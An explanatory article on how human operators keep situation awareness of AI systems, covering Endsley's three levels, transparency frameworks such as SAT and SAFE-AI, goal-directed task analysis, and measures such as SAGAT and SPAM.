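# Methods for improving human situation awareness of AI systems

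## What it means to be aware of an AI system

Situation awareness is a person's current understanding of what is going on in a changing situation, what it means and what is likely to happen next. American fighter crews back from Korea and Vietnam used the phrase for the quality that decided air combat. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, later applied it to air traffic control, power stations, medicine and driving. When an AI system does part of the work, the person in charge has to keep track of the system as well as the world, including what the system is doing, what goal it is working towards, what data it is using and whether it can handle what is coming.

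The usual definition of situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley proposed in 1988, has three levels. Level 1 is noticing the relevant elements of one's surroundings within some "volume of time and space". Level 2 is understanding what those elements mean, and level 3 is "projection of their status in the near future". *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) also uses this definition. It is a US National Academies review of research on people working with AI, written largely with military operations in mind.

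A driver on a motorway in the rain sees brake lights three cars ahead and spray over the road (level 1). She understands that traffic is bunching up and that her own gap is too short for a wet surface (level 2). She expects the van in front to brake within a couple of seconds (level 3), so she takes her foot off the accelerator now. A learner might see the same lights and conclude nothing from them, so perception does not guarantee understanding or prediction. The relevant "volume of time and space" depends on the job. The driver needs only a few hundred metres and the next half-minute, while an air traffic controller needs much more of both.

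### Awareness of the system and awareness of the world

Awareness of an AI system is the part of situation awareness that concerns the system itself, as distinct from the world it acts on. For example, a driver whose car steers and holds its speed automatically might notice that a dashboard icon has turned from green to grey (level 1), understand that the cameras have lost the lane markings and that she must now steer (level 2), and expect that the same thing will probably happen at the roadworks a kilometre ahead (level 3). Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, calls this "agent" awareness and distinguishes it from awareness of the task and its surroundings, and from the awareness that a person and a system need in order to coordinate who does what.

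A person can be aware of their surroundings without being aware of the AI system. Endsley gives the example of a Tesla driver using autopilot, who is free to look around and may at times know the traffic better than if she were steering. But she gets limited information on how the autopilot is functioning, so she can know where every nearby car is without knowing that the autopilot is about to lose the lane. In a study of Tesla drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues, which Endsley cites, 46% believed that the autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency, 21% over-reliance and 15% mind-wandering and fatigued driving. The 46% figure only measures what drivers believed, and Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies found that people's ratings of their awareness correlate very poorly with objective measures of it.

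Conversely, a dispatcher may know that the routing program is running normally, and which map and deadline it is using, but not know that a bridge on the route flooded this morning. An operator, meaning anyone who supervises, directs or decides with the help of an AI system, needs to know about both the system and its environment, because catching a wrong output usually requires comparing it with independent information about the world. In the oversight framework of *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), overseers monitor the operational environment as well as the system's states, processes and outputs.

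### Mental models, trust, transparency and explanation

A mental model is a person's lasting understanding of how a system works and where it fails. The driver's belief that the cameras perform badly in low sun is part of her mental model. Her knowledge that the sun is low now, and that the cameras are performing badly, is awareness. She uses her mental model to decide where to look and to interpret the grey icon, so a wrong model will give her wrong awareness even when the display is accurate. The boundary between the two can also shift. The National Academies committee observes that the division of labour used to be fairly fixed, so people could learn it once. When tasks pass back and forth between person and AI during the work, people also have to keep track of who is doing what.

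The National Academies committee follows Lee and See (2004) in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable to it. A person can trust a system she knows nothing about. Trust also differs from reliance, which is what a person does. Reliance depends on workload, the demands of the task and her confidence in her own skill too, so a busy driver may rely on a system she distrusts.

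Transparency and explainability describe the system, unlike the terms so far. The National Academies committee distinguishes display transparency, which gives a real-time understanding of the system's actions, from explainability, which gives backward-looking information on the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation. *Explainable and Transparent AI* (Endsley, 2019), a set of slides for a human factors conference, adds that explanations focus on why the system acted as it did and are often separate from its outputs. Transparency covers more of what the operator needs and belongs in the interface the operator already uses. In the car, the icon and a line on the screen marking the intended path are display transparency. A message that evening reporting that the system had mistaken a seam of tar for a lane marking is an explanation.

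In the committee's opinion, explanations in fast-moving work mainly improve the mental model for next time, and the decision at hand depends on the display. With enough time to read, both can bear on the decision. (Researchers disagree about how much an operator can usefully take in during the work, as opposed to before or after it.)

Some critics doubt that situation awareness explains anything. If an investigator infers from a pilot's error that he lost awareness, and then explains the error by the loss of awareness, the reasoning is circular. Researchers can avoid this by measuring awareness separately from the outcome, for instance by questioning people in the middle of a task, and testing whether it predicts performance. The National Academies committee cites a 2021 meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where it did. Critics have replied that the analysis included only positive,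 statistically significant correlations, which guaranteed a positive result. Measuring awareness separately still avoids the circularity, but the 47 studies are a poor guide to how strong the link usually is.

### Why automation erodes awareness

People who work with automated systems tend to be slower to detect a problem and then to understand it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. The National Academies committee gives three causes. People are bad at watching for rare events, and worse when they trust the machine. Automated systems often give poor feedback. People who no longer do a task also engage with it less, so they take in less information even when it is in front of them. Endsley cites Gawron's count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing and to work with it correctly.

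Bainbridge (1983) had already explained much of the mechanism in *Ironies of Automation*, which uses other people's studies to make an argument about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to remove them, but leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are typically watching the automatic control and taking over when it fails.

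Both jobs are harder than they look. Vigilance studies show that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control.

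Operators need to understand the plant's current state to take over, and building that understanding takes time. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly when an alarm sounds must act on minimal information, with skills that have faded from disuse, while the process is behaving abnormally.

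She argues that because engineers install the computer to decide faster and consider more factors than a person can, no person can verify its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge, "at some meta-level", whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for the job in the first place, it is unclear how far to trust that assessment.

Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) described a related pattern, the "lumberjack effect", in which more automation gives better results in normal operation but may give worse ones when something fails. Both generalisations rest largely on research with conventional automation, whose rules an engineer could in principle read. Endsley notes in her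 slides that a system built by machine learning has no such rules, and its makers may update it monthly, weekly or even daily.

One remedy is to keep the person in the loop, approving each action, instead of on the loop, supervising a system that acts without waiting. But approval is also demanding with software agents, AI systems that carry out many-step tasks on a computer. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the approver has to keep the agent's plan, goals, current state and past actions in working memory, and current interfaces are not built to support this. Someone can therefore click "approve" at every step and still be out of the loop in the older sense. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that having a person nominally in the loop does not amount to oversight. Supervision also requires a usable mental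 model, situation awareness, and the authority and time to intervene.

### What an operator should know

The National Academies committee identified methods for improving people's awareness of AI systems as a research gap. Its Research Objective 4-3 lists eight things that such research should consider but does not define them. The definitions below are one reasonable interpretation, close to the questions in Endsley's slides.

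| Item | What the operator needs to know | In the driver's car |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Is the system on, in which mode, and healthy? | Steering assistance is active |
| Assignments | Which jobs are the system's and which are the person's? | It steers and holds speed; she decides when to overtake |
| Goals | What is it trying to achieve? | Stay in this lane at 110 km/h |
| Task status | How far along is the current job? | Halfway through a lane change |
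| Data validity | Are its inputs sound? | Spray is covering a camera |
| Confidence | How sure is it of this output? | It rates the lane line as doubtful |
| Ability | Can it handle this situation and the next? | It cannot follow temporary markings |
| Projected actions | What will it do next? | Hand back the steering in ten seconds |

A system's confidence is easy to mistake for its ability, but confidence applies to a single output, while ability applies to a kind of situation. The difference matters most when the two disagree, since a system can be highly confident in an output in a situation it cannot handle. An operator who sees only the confidence figure would then be worse off than one who knows where the system fails. The list also doesn't determine what an interface should display. Designers have separate schemes for that, such as the three-level Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency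 (SAT) model.

The objective also lists three factors by which the needs may vary, one of which is the application. An analyst checking an AI system's label on a satellite image needs to know the quality of the image and the system's confidence in the label, but has little need to know about projected actions, since the system takes none. A commander weighing courses of action (alternative plans proposed for reaching a goal) needs to know which goal the system was optimising and what outcome it predicts for each plan.

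Needs also differ between static systems and learning-enabled ones, whose behaviour changes after deployment through retraining, updates, memory or adaptation. An operator can learn a static system's limits once, but her knowledge of a learning-enabled system's ability can go out of date.

The last factor is timescale. Someone reviewing a week-long task has time to read an explanation, unlike a driver with two seconds to react. In very fast operations such as cyber defence, the committee does not expect people on the loop to step in before an error happens. These people may still be able to switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards, so they need the information relevant to that choice.

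### From display to outcome

Why should any of this make the work go better? The National Academies committee holds that a person and an AI system will outperform either alone only if the person can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, decide accurately on the basis of its input and control it in time. Much of the case for better displays comes down to a shorter chain:

1. Showing people information about the system makes them aware of it.
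2. Awareness leads to calibrated reliance, meaning that people rely on the system as far as its actual reliability in the case at hand warrants.
3. Calibrated reliance improves outcomes.

Each premise is an empirical claim that could be false. Researchers cannot determine which premises held from an experiment that changes the display and records only the final score.

The National Academies committee points out that transparency helps only once the operator's attention is on the AI system, but automation is usually meant to let her attend to something else. Transparency can also fail if a crowded display takes more time to read than she has.

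An operator may know that the system is unreliable today and rely on it anyway because she has three other tasks to do. Reliance can also change without any gain in awareness. The National Academies committee cites studies in which explanations raised trust, with a risk of over-reliance, even when they contained no meaningful information. Endsley adds that people tend to anchor on a system's recommendation and then look for information to compare with it, so their judgement of the case is no longer independent.

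A review by Chiou and Lee (2021), quoted by the National Academies committee, challenges the third premise, although it seems almost self-evident. According to the review, conflicting results show that calibrating trust is not enough for superior performance. If a person and the system make errors on the same cases, it makes no difference which of them she follows. Sometimes she does better to rely on a system that performs the task worse than she would, because that frees her for something more important. A person's reliance can also be well calibrated when she is unable to act on it. For example, a driver may correctly judge that the system cannot handle roadworks, but only half a second before reaching them, when it is too late to steer.

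## Working out what the operator needs to know

The eight kinds of knowledge apply to almost any AI system, so they are too general to design a display from. A driver and a dispatcher both need to know about a system's ability, but they need different facts about it. Human factors researchers often use goal-directed task analysis to find out which facts an operator needs. They ask experienced people about their goals, the decisions those goals involve and what they have to know to make each decision.

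### From goals to requirements

*Protocols for CTA*, a manual on cognitive task analysis (the study of the thinking that skilled work requires), sets out the procedure. The analyst reads up on the job, interviews experts one at a time, and drafts a hierarchy with goals at the top, decisions below them and information requirements at the bottom. She shows parts of the draft to more experts, revises it after each round, then sends it to a larger group to check. She can also watch people at work to see whether the hierarchy accounts for everything they do and look for. The interviews commonly take 3 to 10 sessions.

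An overall goal typically divides into three to six main goals, and those into subgoals. A goal has to require thought and be essential to the job. Filling in a report or calling a colleague is a task rather than a goal, and tasks change with the technology. For example, pilots navigate very differently in an automated cockpit, but they still need to know how far they are from the desired course.

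The analyst writes the decisions under each subgoal as questions. Each question should require the operator to combine several pieces of information, as in "how will enemy courses of action affect friendly objectives?" If a single fact would answer the question, that fact is a requirement and belongs one level lower. Yes-or-no questions don't normally qualify either, although the manual gives "Can I safely deploy my assets?" as an example for an Army intelligence officer.

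The analyst then lists everything the operator needs to know to answer each question, sorted by Endsley's three levels. Experts often name raw data, such as altitude, so the interviewer asks why they need it. They use altitude to judge how far the aircraft is from its assigned altitude or from the ground, and knowing that distance is a level 2 requirement. When an expert names something broad, like the enemy's strengths, the interviewer asks what the expert would need to know to assess them.

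### A worked example

Suppose a dispatcher sends medical supplies to hospitals, and an AI system recommends the routes. Her overall goal is to get the supplies there in time. One of her main goals is to plan deliveries, and a subgoal is to choose a route for the next van. For this subgoal, she has to decide how road conditions will affect each route and how far to rely on the recommended one.

Asked what she needs for the second decision, the dispatcher might mention the date of the system's map (level 1). Why does she need it? A bridge flooded this morning, and an older map will still show it as open (level 2). Why does that matter? The van would have to turn back and would miss its two o'clock deadline (level 3). More questions of this kind produce a short list:

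| Level | About the roads | About the routing system |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Projection | Arrival time by each route; whether more bridges will close | Whether it will reroute the van if a road closes on the way |
| 2. Comprehension | Which closures affect which routes; how much time there is to spare | Whether its map predates the flood; whether its goal matches hers |
| 1. Perception | Reported closures; traffic; the deadline | The recommended route; the date of its map; the goal and deadline it is using |

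The list leaves out task status because the system has finished before she has to decide. Some entries use information from both columns. For example, to work out whether the map predates the flood, she needs to know the map's date and when the bridge closed.

The manual tells analysts to list requirements without reference to technology, which causes a problem when the method is applied to AI systems. Read strictly, the rule would remove the right-hand column, since the dispatcher would have the same goal if she used a paper map. The example keeps the column only because it treats her reliance on the system as a separate decision. An analyst who forgets to ask about reliance could cover the roads thoroughly but leave out everything the dispatcher needs to know about the AI.

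Real analyses are much longer. For *Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking* (2021), Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin interviewed eight pilots about docking at one wharf on the Saint Lawrence River, a job that did not involve an AI system. They found 8 main goals, 50 subgoals and decisions, and 116 requirements (80 at level 1, 26 at level 2 and 10 at level 3). To make the turn into the basin, for instance, a pilot needs to know the force and direction of the wind and current (level 1), their effect on the ship's drift (level 2) and the ship's expected position at the turn (level 3). The pilots used two docking strategies when coming downstream but had similar goals and requirements, which supports the manual's advice to analyse goals instead of tasks. But the advice is hard to follow consistently. The main goals include "Moor the tugs to the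 vessel", which looks like a task, and the level 1 requirements include the electronic chart display, which is a piece of technology.

The pilots also had to describe the manoeuvre from memory, so they may have left out things they do without thinking. *Protocols for CTA* acknowledges that the method is fairly subjective. If the AI system is newly built, nobody has experience of supervising it. People who did the job without the system can explain the job's goals, but not how the system tends to fail.

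### Lyons's models, SAT and SAFE-AI

Designers can also start from a published scheme of what a system should reveal. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, proposed one for robots. It is a conceptual paper with no experiment of its own. Lyons thinks that a robot's users need four models of it:

- The intentional model covers why people built the robot and the broad principles on which it acts, including whether it may ever override a human instruction.
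- The task model covers its current goal, its progress, its errors and its capabilities in the present context.
- The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions.
- The environment model covers what it has detected about terrain, weather, hostile activity and time limits.

Lyons illustrates these with a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot. An operator who knows it is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone, but one who thinks it should be flying back to base will suspect a fault. If the operator also knows that the robot combines satellite images with data from ground sensors, and learns that someone has compromised the sensors, she can take more control of its navigation.

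Two more models concern the robot's information about people. The teamwork model covers who is responsible for which task and how much autonomy the robot currently has. The human state model covers the person's workload, emotions and fatigue. Lyons suggests conveying all this through training as well as the interface, with training especially useful for the intentional and analytical models. The display would then not need to show facts that seldom change.

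Chen, Procci and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed the SAT model in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014) by combining three older ideas. They took the three-level structure from Endsley. The belief-desire-intention framework, which computer scientists use to describe software agents, supplied the contents of an agent's decision: its information about the world (beliefs), the goals it would like to achieve (desires) and those it has committed to (intentions). Lee and See's work on trust contributed purpose (whether people are using the system as its designer intended), process (whether its algorithm suits the task) and performance (how reliable, predictable and capable it is). Lee later proposed that displays should show all three, and their history, in simplified form.

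At SAT level 1 the operator sees the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 adds the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds the outcomes it predicts, the likelihood of success and any uncertainty in those predictions. The dispatcher's screen might show the route and the goal of minimising distance (level 1), a note that the route avoids low bridges because the van is tall (level 2), and an expected arrival between 13:30 and 13:50 (level 3).

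*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) extended the approach from agents to AI systems in general, including ones that only classify images. Its level 1 covers what the system did or is doing, including inputs and outputs. Level 2 covers why the system did so and what this means in terms of its goals. Level 3 covers what the system will do next, what it would do in other circumstances and what would have to change for it to produce a different output. With level 3 information, the dispatcher could find out how much later the deadline would have to be for the system to choose the motorway.

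Their example is a hypothetical planetary rover that looks for water. An engineer monitors its health and a scientist monitors its experiments. The engineer needs to know the battery level (level 1), how much power the rover needs to reach the next site (level 2) and whether it has enough to get there and carry out the experiment (level 3).

| Information | Lyons | SAT (2014) | SAFE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
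| Current goal | Task model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Reasons for an action | Analytical model | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Surroundings | Environment model | Level 2, as constraints | Level 1, as inputs |
| Limits and likely errors | Task model | Level 3 | Level 3, as predicted failures |
| What would change the output | No separate place | No separate place | Level 3 |
| The person's workload and fatigue | Human state model | Absent | Affects when and how much to explain |

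### Where the schemes differ

Sanneman and Shah describe SAT as agent-centric, because it starts from the attributes of an agent, and their own framework, SAFE-AI, as human-centric, because it starts from what a person needs to know. They argue that SAT would cover the rover's plan and constraints but not which image features led it to classify a rock as it did. SAT might also give the engineer facts that only the scientist needs. But the levels in both frameworks list facts about a system. SAFE-AI is human-centric mainly because it tells designers to run a goal-directed task analysis before choosing from the list, and designers could do the same with SAT. Sanneman and Shah regard the two frameworks as complementary.

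The schemes also differ on where to put the agent's current goal. SAT places it at level 1, with the agent's other basic facts, while SAFE-AI places it at level 2 because a goal can explain an action. Either choice is defensible, since "minimise distance" is a basic fact the dispatcher can read on her screen, but it also explains why the route crosses the river. *Protocols for CTA* advises analysts not to worry much about assigning levels, since an item can move between them. The choice does matter for experiments, however, because a level 1 display shows the goal under SAT but not under SAFE-AI, so "level 1" results from the two are not directly comparable.

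In Endsley's theory, the levels build on one another because people project what will happen from what they have perceived and understood. Chen and colleagues say that transparency need not be cumulative. Someone short of time may need only the agent's proposed action (level 1) and the projected outcome (level 3). The two claims are compatible because Endsley describes a person's understanding, while Chen and colleagues describe what a display shows. For example, a display can calculate an arrival time that the dispatcher would otherwise have to work out herself.

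But leaving out the reasons has a drawback. In an update of the model, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), Chen and colleagues imagine an agent whose plan satisfies three constraints, one of which the operator knows to be unimportant. If the agent doesn't reveal its reasoning, she may not realise that a better plan is available. There is little experimental evidence on this trade-off. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies of transparency levels, all of which added each new layer on top of the earlier ones, so none tested actions and outcomes without reasons.

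The 2018 update also added teamwork and two-way communication, which brings SAT closer to Lyons's model. The person and the agent share their goals, reasoning and projections with each other, and the person can correct the agent's assumptions as well as read them.

The National Academies committee compared a wider set of recommendations from seven groups of authors, including Chen, Lyons, Endsley, and Lee and See. Most of the lists include what the system is doing and its mode, if it has modes. There is also general agreement on its goals, its plans and its progress or performance. Beyond that the lists diverge:

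- Endsley and Wickens emphasise the raw data that the system is taking into account.
- Lyons includes features of the environment that could affect its performance.
- Chen, and Lee and See, include its past performance.
- Lyons, the US Air Force and the later version of SAT include information about the team.

The lists are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. SAT borrows from Endsley and from Lee and See, and its update borrows from Lyons. A designer who kept only the items that every list recommends could also miss something crucial. The dispatcher most needs to know whether the map is out of date, but only some of the lists emphasise information about the system's data. The committee concluded that researchers still need to establish which information is most valuable to show in real time.

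### The problem of overload

Showing everything on every list could overload the operator. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise as a display adds information. Sanneman and Shah suggest Miller's old rule that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory as a guide to how much to explain at once. The docking analysis alone produced 116 requirements. Goal-directed task analysis also tends to produce long lists, because *Protocols for CTA* recommends keeping an item that some experts use even if others say they don't need it.

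The evidence is mixed on whether giving operators more information increases their workload. According to the National Academies committee, some research found that showing uncertainty increased workload, but several other studies found that greater transparency did not increase perceived workload. A display can also save effort if it does a calculation for the operator. But extra information can hurt performance even when operators don't feel overloaded. Bhaskara found that explaining an agent's reasoning generally helped operators, but in some studies they performed worse when given still more information.

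*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes a simulated convoy task in which an agent recommended route changes. Giving the reason for a change, such as dense fog ahead, helped people who had limited information about their surroundings. The benefit disappeared when the display added that the report was an hour old. The age of a report is relevant, but people had to work out for themselves whether an hour-old report of fog was still accurate. The dispatcher would have the same trouble with the date of a map. A message that the map predates a closure on the recommended route would be more useful, because it gives her the level 2 meaning along with the level 1 fact.

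Integrated graphics are one way to fit more into a display. Chen and colleagues describe designs by Kilgore and Voshell that draw each unmanned vehicle as an icon. The icon is larger the sooner the vehicle could reach the target, and its opacity shows how well the vehicle's equipment suits the mission. The operator can see at a glance why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle. But an icon can encode too much. Another design, by de Visser and colleagues, packed five kinds of evidence about trust into a single icon. Chen and colleagues object that it has too many combinations to remember, and that two quite different situations can look nearly the same.

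Ecological interface design offers a more systematic method. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed it in the late 1980s and early 1990s, after research on the reliability of complex systems such as nuclear plants. They wanted to make the constraints of the work visible, so that an operator can see when something has broken one of them, even if the designer never anticipated the cause. The analyst describes the work at five levels, from top to bottom: its purposes, the laws that govern it, the processes involved, the equipment, and the equipment's physical form. The analyst can move down the levels to see how the system achieves something, or up to see why a part is there.

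This depends less on experts' memories, because the analysis begins with the work domain rather than with what operators say they need. Chen and colleagues report that studies consistently found that these interfaces helped people understand and predict agents. The method applies readily to constraints such as fuel. A display might show a vehicle's fuel as an array of blocks, with a red line at the refuelling limit, so that a plan that uses too much visibly crosses the line. The method is harder to apply to the inside of a learned image classifier, where there may be no known law to depict.

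Another option is to filter information by role. In the rover example, the engineer and the scientist each get what they need for their work, plus shared items such as the planned experiments. But the filter may remove something that becomes important in an unusual situation. If a low battery forces the rover to skip a promising rock, a scientist who can't see the battery level may think the system has misjudged the rock.

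Designers can also let people ask for details. The National Academies committee leaves open whether information is best presented continuously, in sequence or on demand. Requests make sense when the dispatcher already doubts a route and wants to know the reason for it. But if she doesn't know the map is out of date, she has no reason to ask when it was last updated, so the system needs to warn her.

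## Measuring awareness of an AI system

If an AI system warns a dispatcher that its map predates a flood, the warning helps only if the dispatcher notices it and understands what it means for the route, so designers have to test what operators know. According to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), better situation awareness is a common requirement for systems under test, but testers have no single standard way to measure it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, found 38 different measurement tools. The tools with the most evidence behind them use questions that have right and wrong answers.

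### Freezing the task

The best-known measure of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. While the operator works in a simulator, the experimenter stops the simulation without warning at a random moment and blanks the screens. The operator answers questions about the situation at that moment, then resumes the simulation. Afterwards, the experimenter compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. The questions come from a goal-directed task analysis, so a pilot might have to give her height above the ground, while a dispatcher might have to give the number of closed bridges.

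Small details of the procedure affect the results. *Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends waiting at least three minutes before the first freeze, leaving three to six minutes between freezes, and keeping each freeze under two minutes. A session needs at least two or three freezes, with about 10 to 15 questions each. The questions should cover a wide range, since operators who can predict them may memorise the answers. Experimenters should score the three levels separately, because a combined score would make someone who read every value on the screen but understood none of them appear moderately aware.

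SAGAT can reveal a false belief that the operator holds with complete confidence. But the task has to stop while the operator answers questions, which rules out using SAGAT in a real ambulance or during a live cyber attack. Sarter and Woods argued in 1995 that the questions may also alter the awareness they are supposed to measure. A dispatcher who is asked for the date of the map will probably pay more attention to the map afterward. Endsley found 11 studies that checked whether SAGAT harmed performance or increased workload, and none detected either effect. This suggests that stopping the task does little to disrupt it, but the questions could still change what people attend to.

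### Asking while the work goes on

Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, object to blanking the screens. An air traffic controller doesn't need to memorise an aircraft's call sign if she knows where to look for it. Their alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the screens on and measures how quickly the operator answers questions, since a slow answer suggests that she had to search.

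Durso and colleagues tried both methods on 12 air traffic control instructors, who handled simulated traffic without an AI system. For SPAM, the experimenter rang the controller's landline, read out a question and started a timer. Half the questions were about the present ("Which has the lower altitude", followed by two call signs) and half were about the future, such as whether two aircraft would come into conflict. Controllers who did better on questions about the future had fewer control actions left to perform when the session ended, while those who did better on questions about the present had more. Durso and colleagues suggest that concentrating on the present may come at the expense of the future. With 12 people and a lenient statistical threshold, this is weak evidence, but it is a good reason to score the two kinds of question separately.

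SPAM also lets the operator put off a question until she is ready. She will tend to answer in quiet moments, so the method can miss the busy ones, when her awareness is probably worst. The questions also impaired performance or raised workload in 6 of the 15 SPAM studies that Endsley examined.

In two further sessions, Durso and colleagues planted errors, such as a pilot reading back an instruction wrongly, and timed how long the controller took to correct them. Testers could do the same with an AI system by secretly giving the routing program an old map. This method requires no questions, but if the dispatcher fails to react, the tester can't tell whether she overlooked the map's date, misunderstood it or was too busy to act on it.

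### Endsley's comparison of SAGAT and SPAM

Endsley (2021) drew on 243 studies in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*. She counted how often each method detected a difference between conditions that should have differed, such as an old display and an improved one. SAGAT did so in 94% of cases, SPAM in 64% and other real-time questions in 73%. SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance about equally well.

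The 94% comes from 64 studies that followed the recommended procedure. Across all 152 SAGAT studies the figure was 85.5%, which is still well above SPAM's. A high detection rate is also ambiguous, because the differences may not have been real. A method that found an improvement in every new display, including the useless ones, would score 100%. Endsley is also evaluating a method she invented, although the studies come from many researchers.

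Her results on performance are weaker. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, point out that a study got full marks for predicting performance if at least one of its correlations was positive and statistically significant. The typical study had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, each test has a 41% chance of reaching significance. The chance that at least one of three independent tests does so is

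1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79

With no true correlation, it would still be 14%. Endsley left out non-significant results that made up about half the total. When Bakdash and colleagues put them back, her average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

A larger meta-analysis by Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) covered 678 effects from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance, which means awareness accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association. A display that raises people's scores on awareness questions may therefore do little for their performance, so an experiment has to measure both.

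### Ratings of awareness, trust and satisfaction

A much easier way to measure awareness is to ask people how aware they were. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate the demands on their attention, how much attention they had to give, and how well they understood the situation. Researchers can collect these ratings after real work as well as in a simulator.

A dispatcher who has overlooked the map's date doesn't know that she has overlooked it, so she may rate her awareness as excellent. This helps explain why Endsley found that self-ratings correlate poorly with objective measures. Self-ratings also tend to follow people's confidence and workload, and people rate themselves more highly when the task has gone well. Confidence is still worth recording alongside the answers to factual questions, because a dispatcher who is wrong probably won't check the map if she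 is certain, but may if she is unsure.

Measuring trust is an even poorer substitute for measuring awareness. Sanneman and Shah observe in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* that much research on explainable AI aims to increase trust. They cite one experiment that asked people whether they trusted a robot and whether their trust had increased, without considering whether the robot deserved it. Chen and colleagues don't expect transparency to generally increase trust. A good display should lower trust in an unreliable system, so an increase in trust doesn't by itself show whether the display helped or misled people.

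Satisfaction is also a poor measure of awareness, because people may like a fluent explanation that doesn't help them predict what the system will do. Some questionnaires ask users whether they understand how an algorithm works, but this only measures whether they feel they understand it.

### Questions about an AI system

Sanneman and Shah propose a version of SAGAT restricted to the AI system's behaviour. Its questions would follow SAFE-AI's levels: what the system did, why, and what it will do next or would do otherwise. A tester might freeze the dispatcher's simulation and ask these:

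| Level | Question | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which route did the system recommend for van 4? | The system's log |
| 1 | What is the date of the map it used? | The system's log |
| 2 | Is it minimising distance or time? | The objective in its code |
| 2 | Why did it choose the river road over the motorway? | The costs it calculated for each |
| 3 | What will it do if the bridge closes while the van is on its way? | Running the simulation on with the bridge closed |
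| 3 | How slow would the river road have to be for it to choose the motorway? | Rerunning it with heavier traffic |

The second "why" question names an alternative because, as Sanneman and Shah note, people who ask for an explanation usually have an alternative in mind. The last two questions test different abilities. To answer the question about the closed bridge, the dispatcher has to reason forwards from a change to its result, while the question about traffic requires her to work back from a result to the change that would produce it.

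To test projection, the tester has to ask about something the display doesn't show directly. An arrival time is a prediction, but if the display shows 13:40, a dispatcher can answer correctly just by reading it from the screen. It's also sensible to include questions about the roads, in case a more detailed display about the AI system has drawn her attention away from them.

### What counts as the right answer

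The tester can easily mark answers to "why" questions about the route planner, because it calculates an explicit cost for each route. Suppose instead that a neural network labels a dark shape in a satellite image as a truck, and the tester asks an analyst why. The label results from a very large number of learned weights, and the log contains no reason against which the tester could check the analyst's answer.

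To score an analyst's account of why a network classified an image as it did, a researcher could compare it with the output of an explanation tool. One such tool, LIME, fits a simple model that approximates the network's behaviour around that image, then lists the features that mattered most. But the approximation can be wrong, and an analyst who repeated a wrong explanation would be marked correct. Sanneman and Shah warn that a system may classify things well but explain poorly which factors affected its classifications. A language model's written account of its own reasons is no safer as an answer key unless someone has tested it independently.

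A better approach is to ask how the output would differ if the input changed. For example, the tester can ask whether the network would still have output "truck" without the shadow, then edit out the shadow, run the network again and check the answer against the result. Under SAFE-AI, this turns a level 2 question into a level 3 one.

The answers still need careful interpretation. An edited image may look unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network's response could be an artefact of the editing. If the shadow and the wheels are each enough to produce the label, removing only one won't change it, and the tester might wrongly conclude that neither matters. If a system's output varies from run to run, the tester has to run it many times and ask how often the label would change. An analyst might also predict the system's responses correctly from experience, without understanding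 the mechanism. That may be enough for catching errors, as long as new images resemble the ones she has learned from.

### Measuring reliance

Researchers can also look at what operators do with the system's advice. Chen and colleagues classify these decisions using signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart from how inclined she is to say yes. If the system is right, accepting its advice is a hit and rejecting it is a miss. If the system is wrong, accepting is a false alarm and rejecting is a correct rejection. (A "false alarm" here is the operator's mistake and has nothing to do with a warning from the system.)

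The hit rate *H* is the share of right advice that she accepts, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of wrong advice that she accepts:

*H* = hits / (hits + misses)

*F* = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)

Sensitivity, *d′*, and bias, *c*, are then

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

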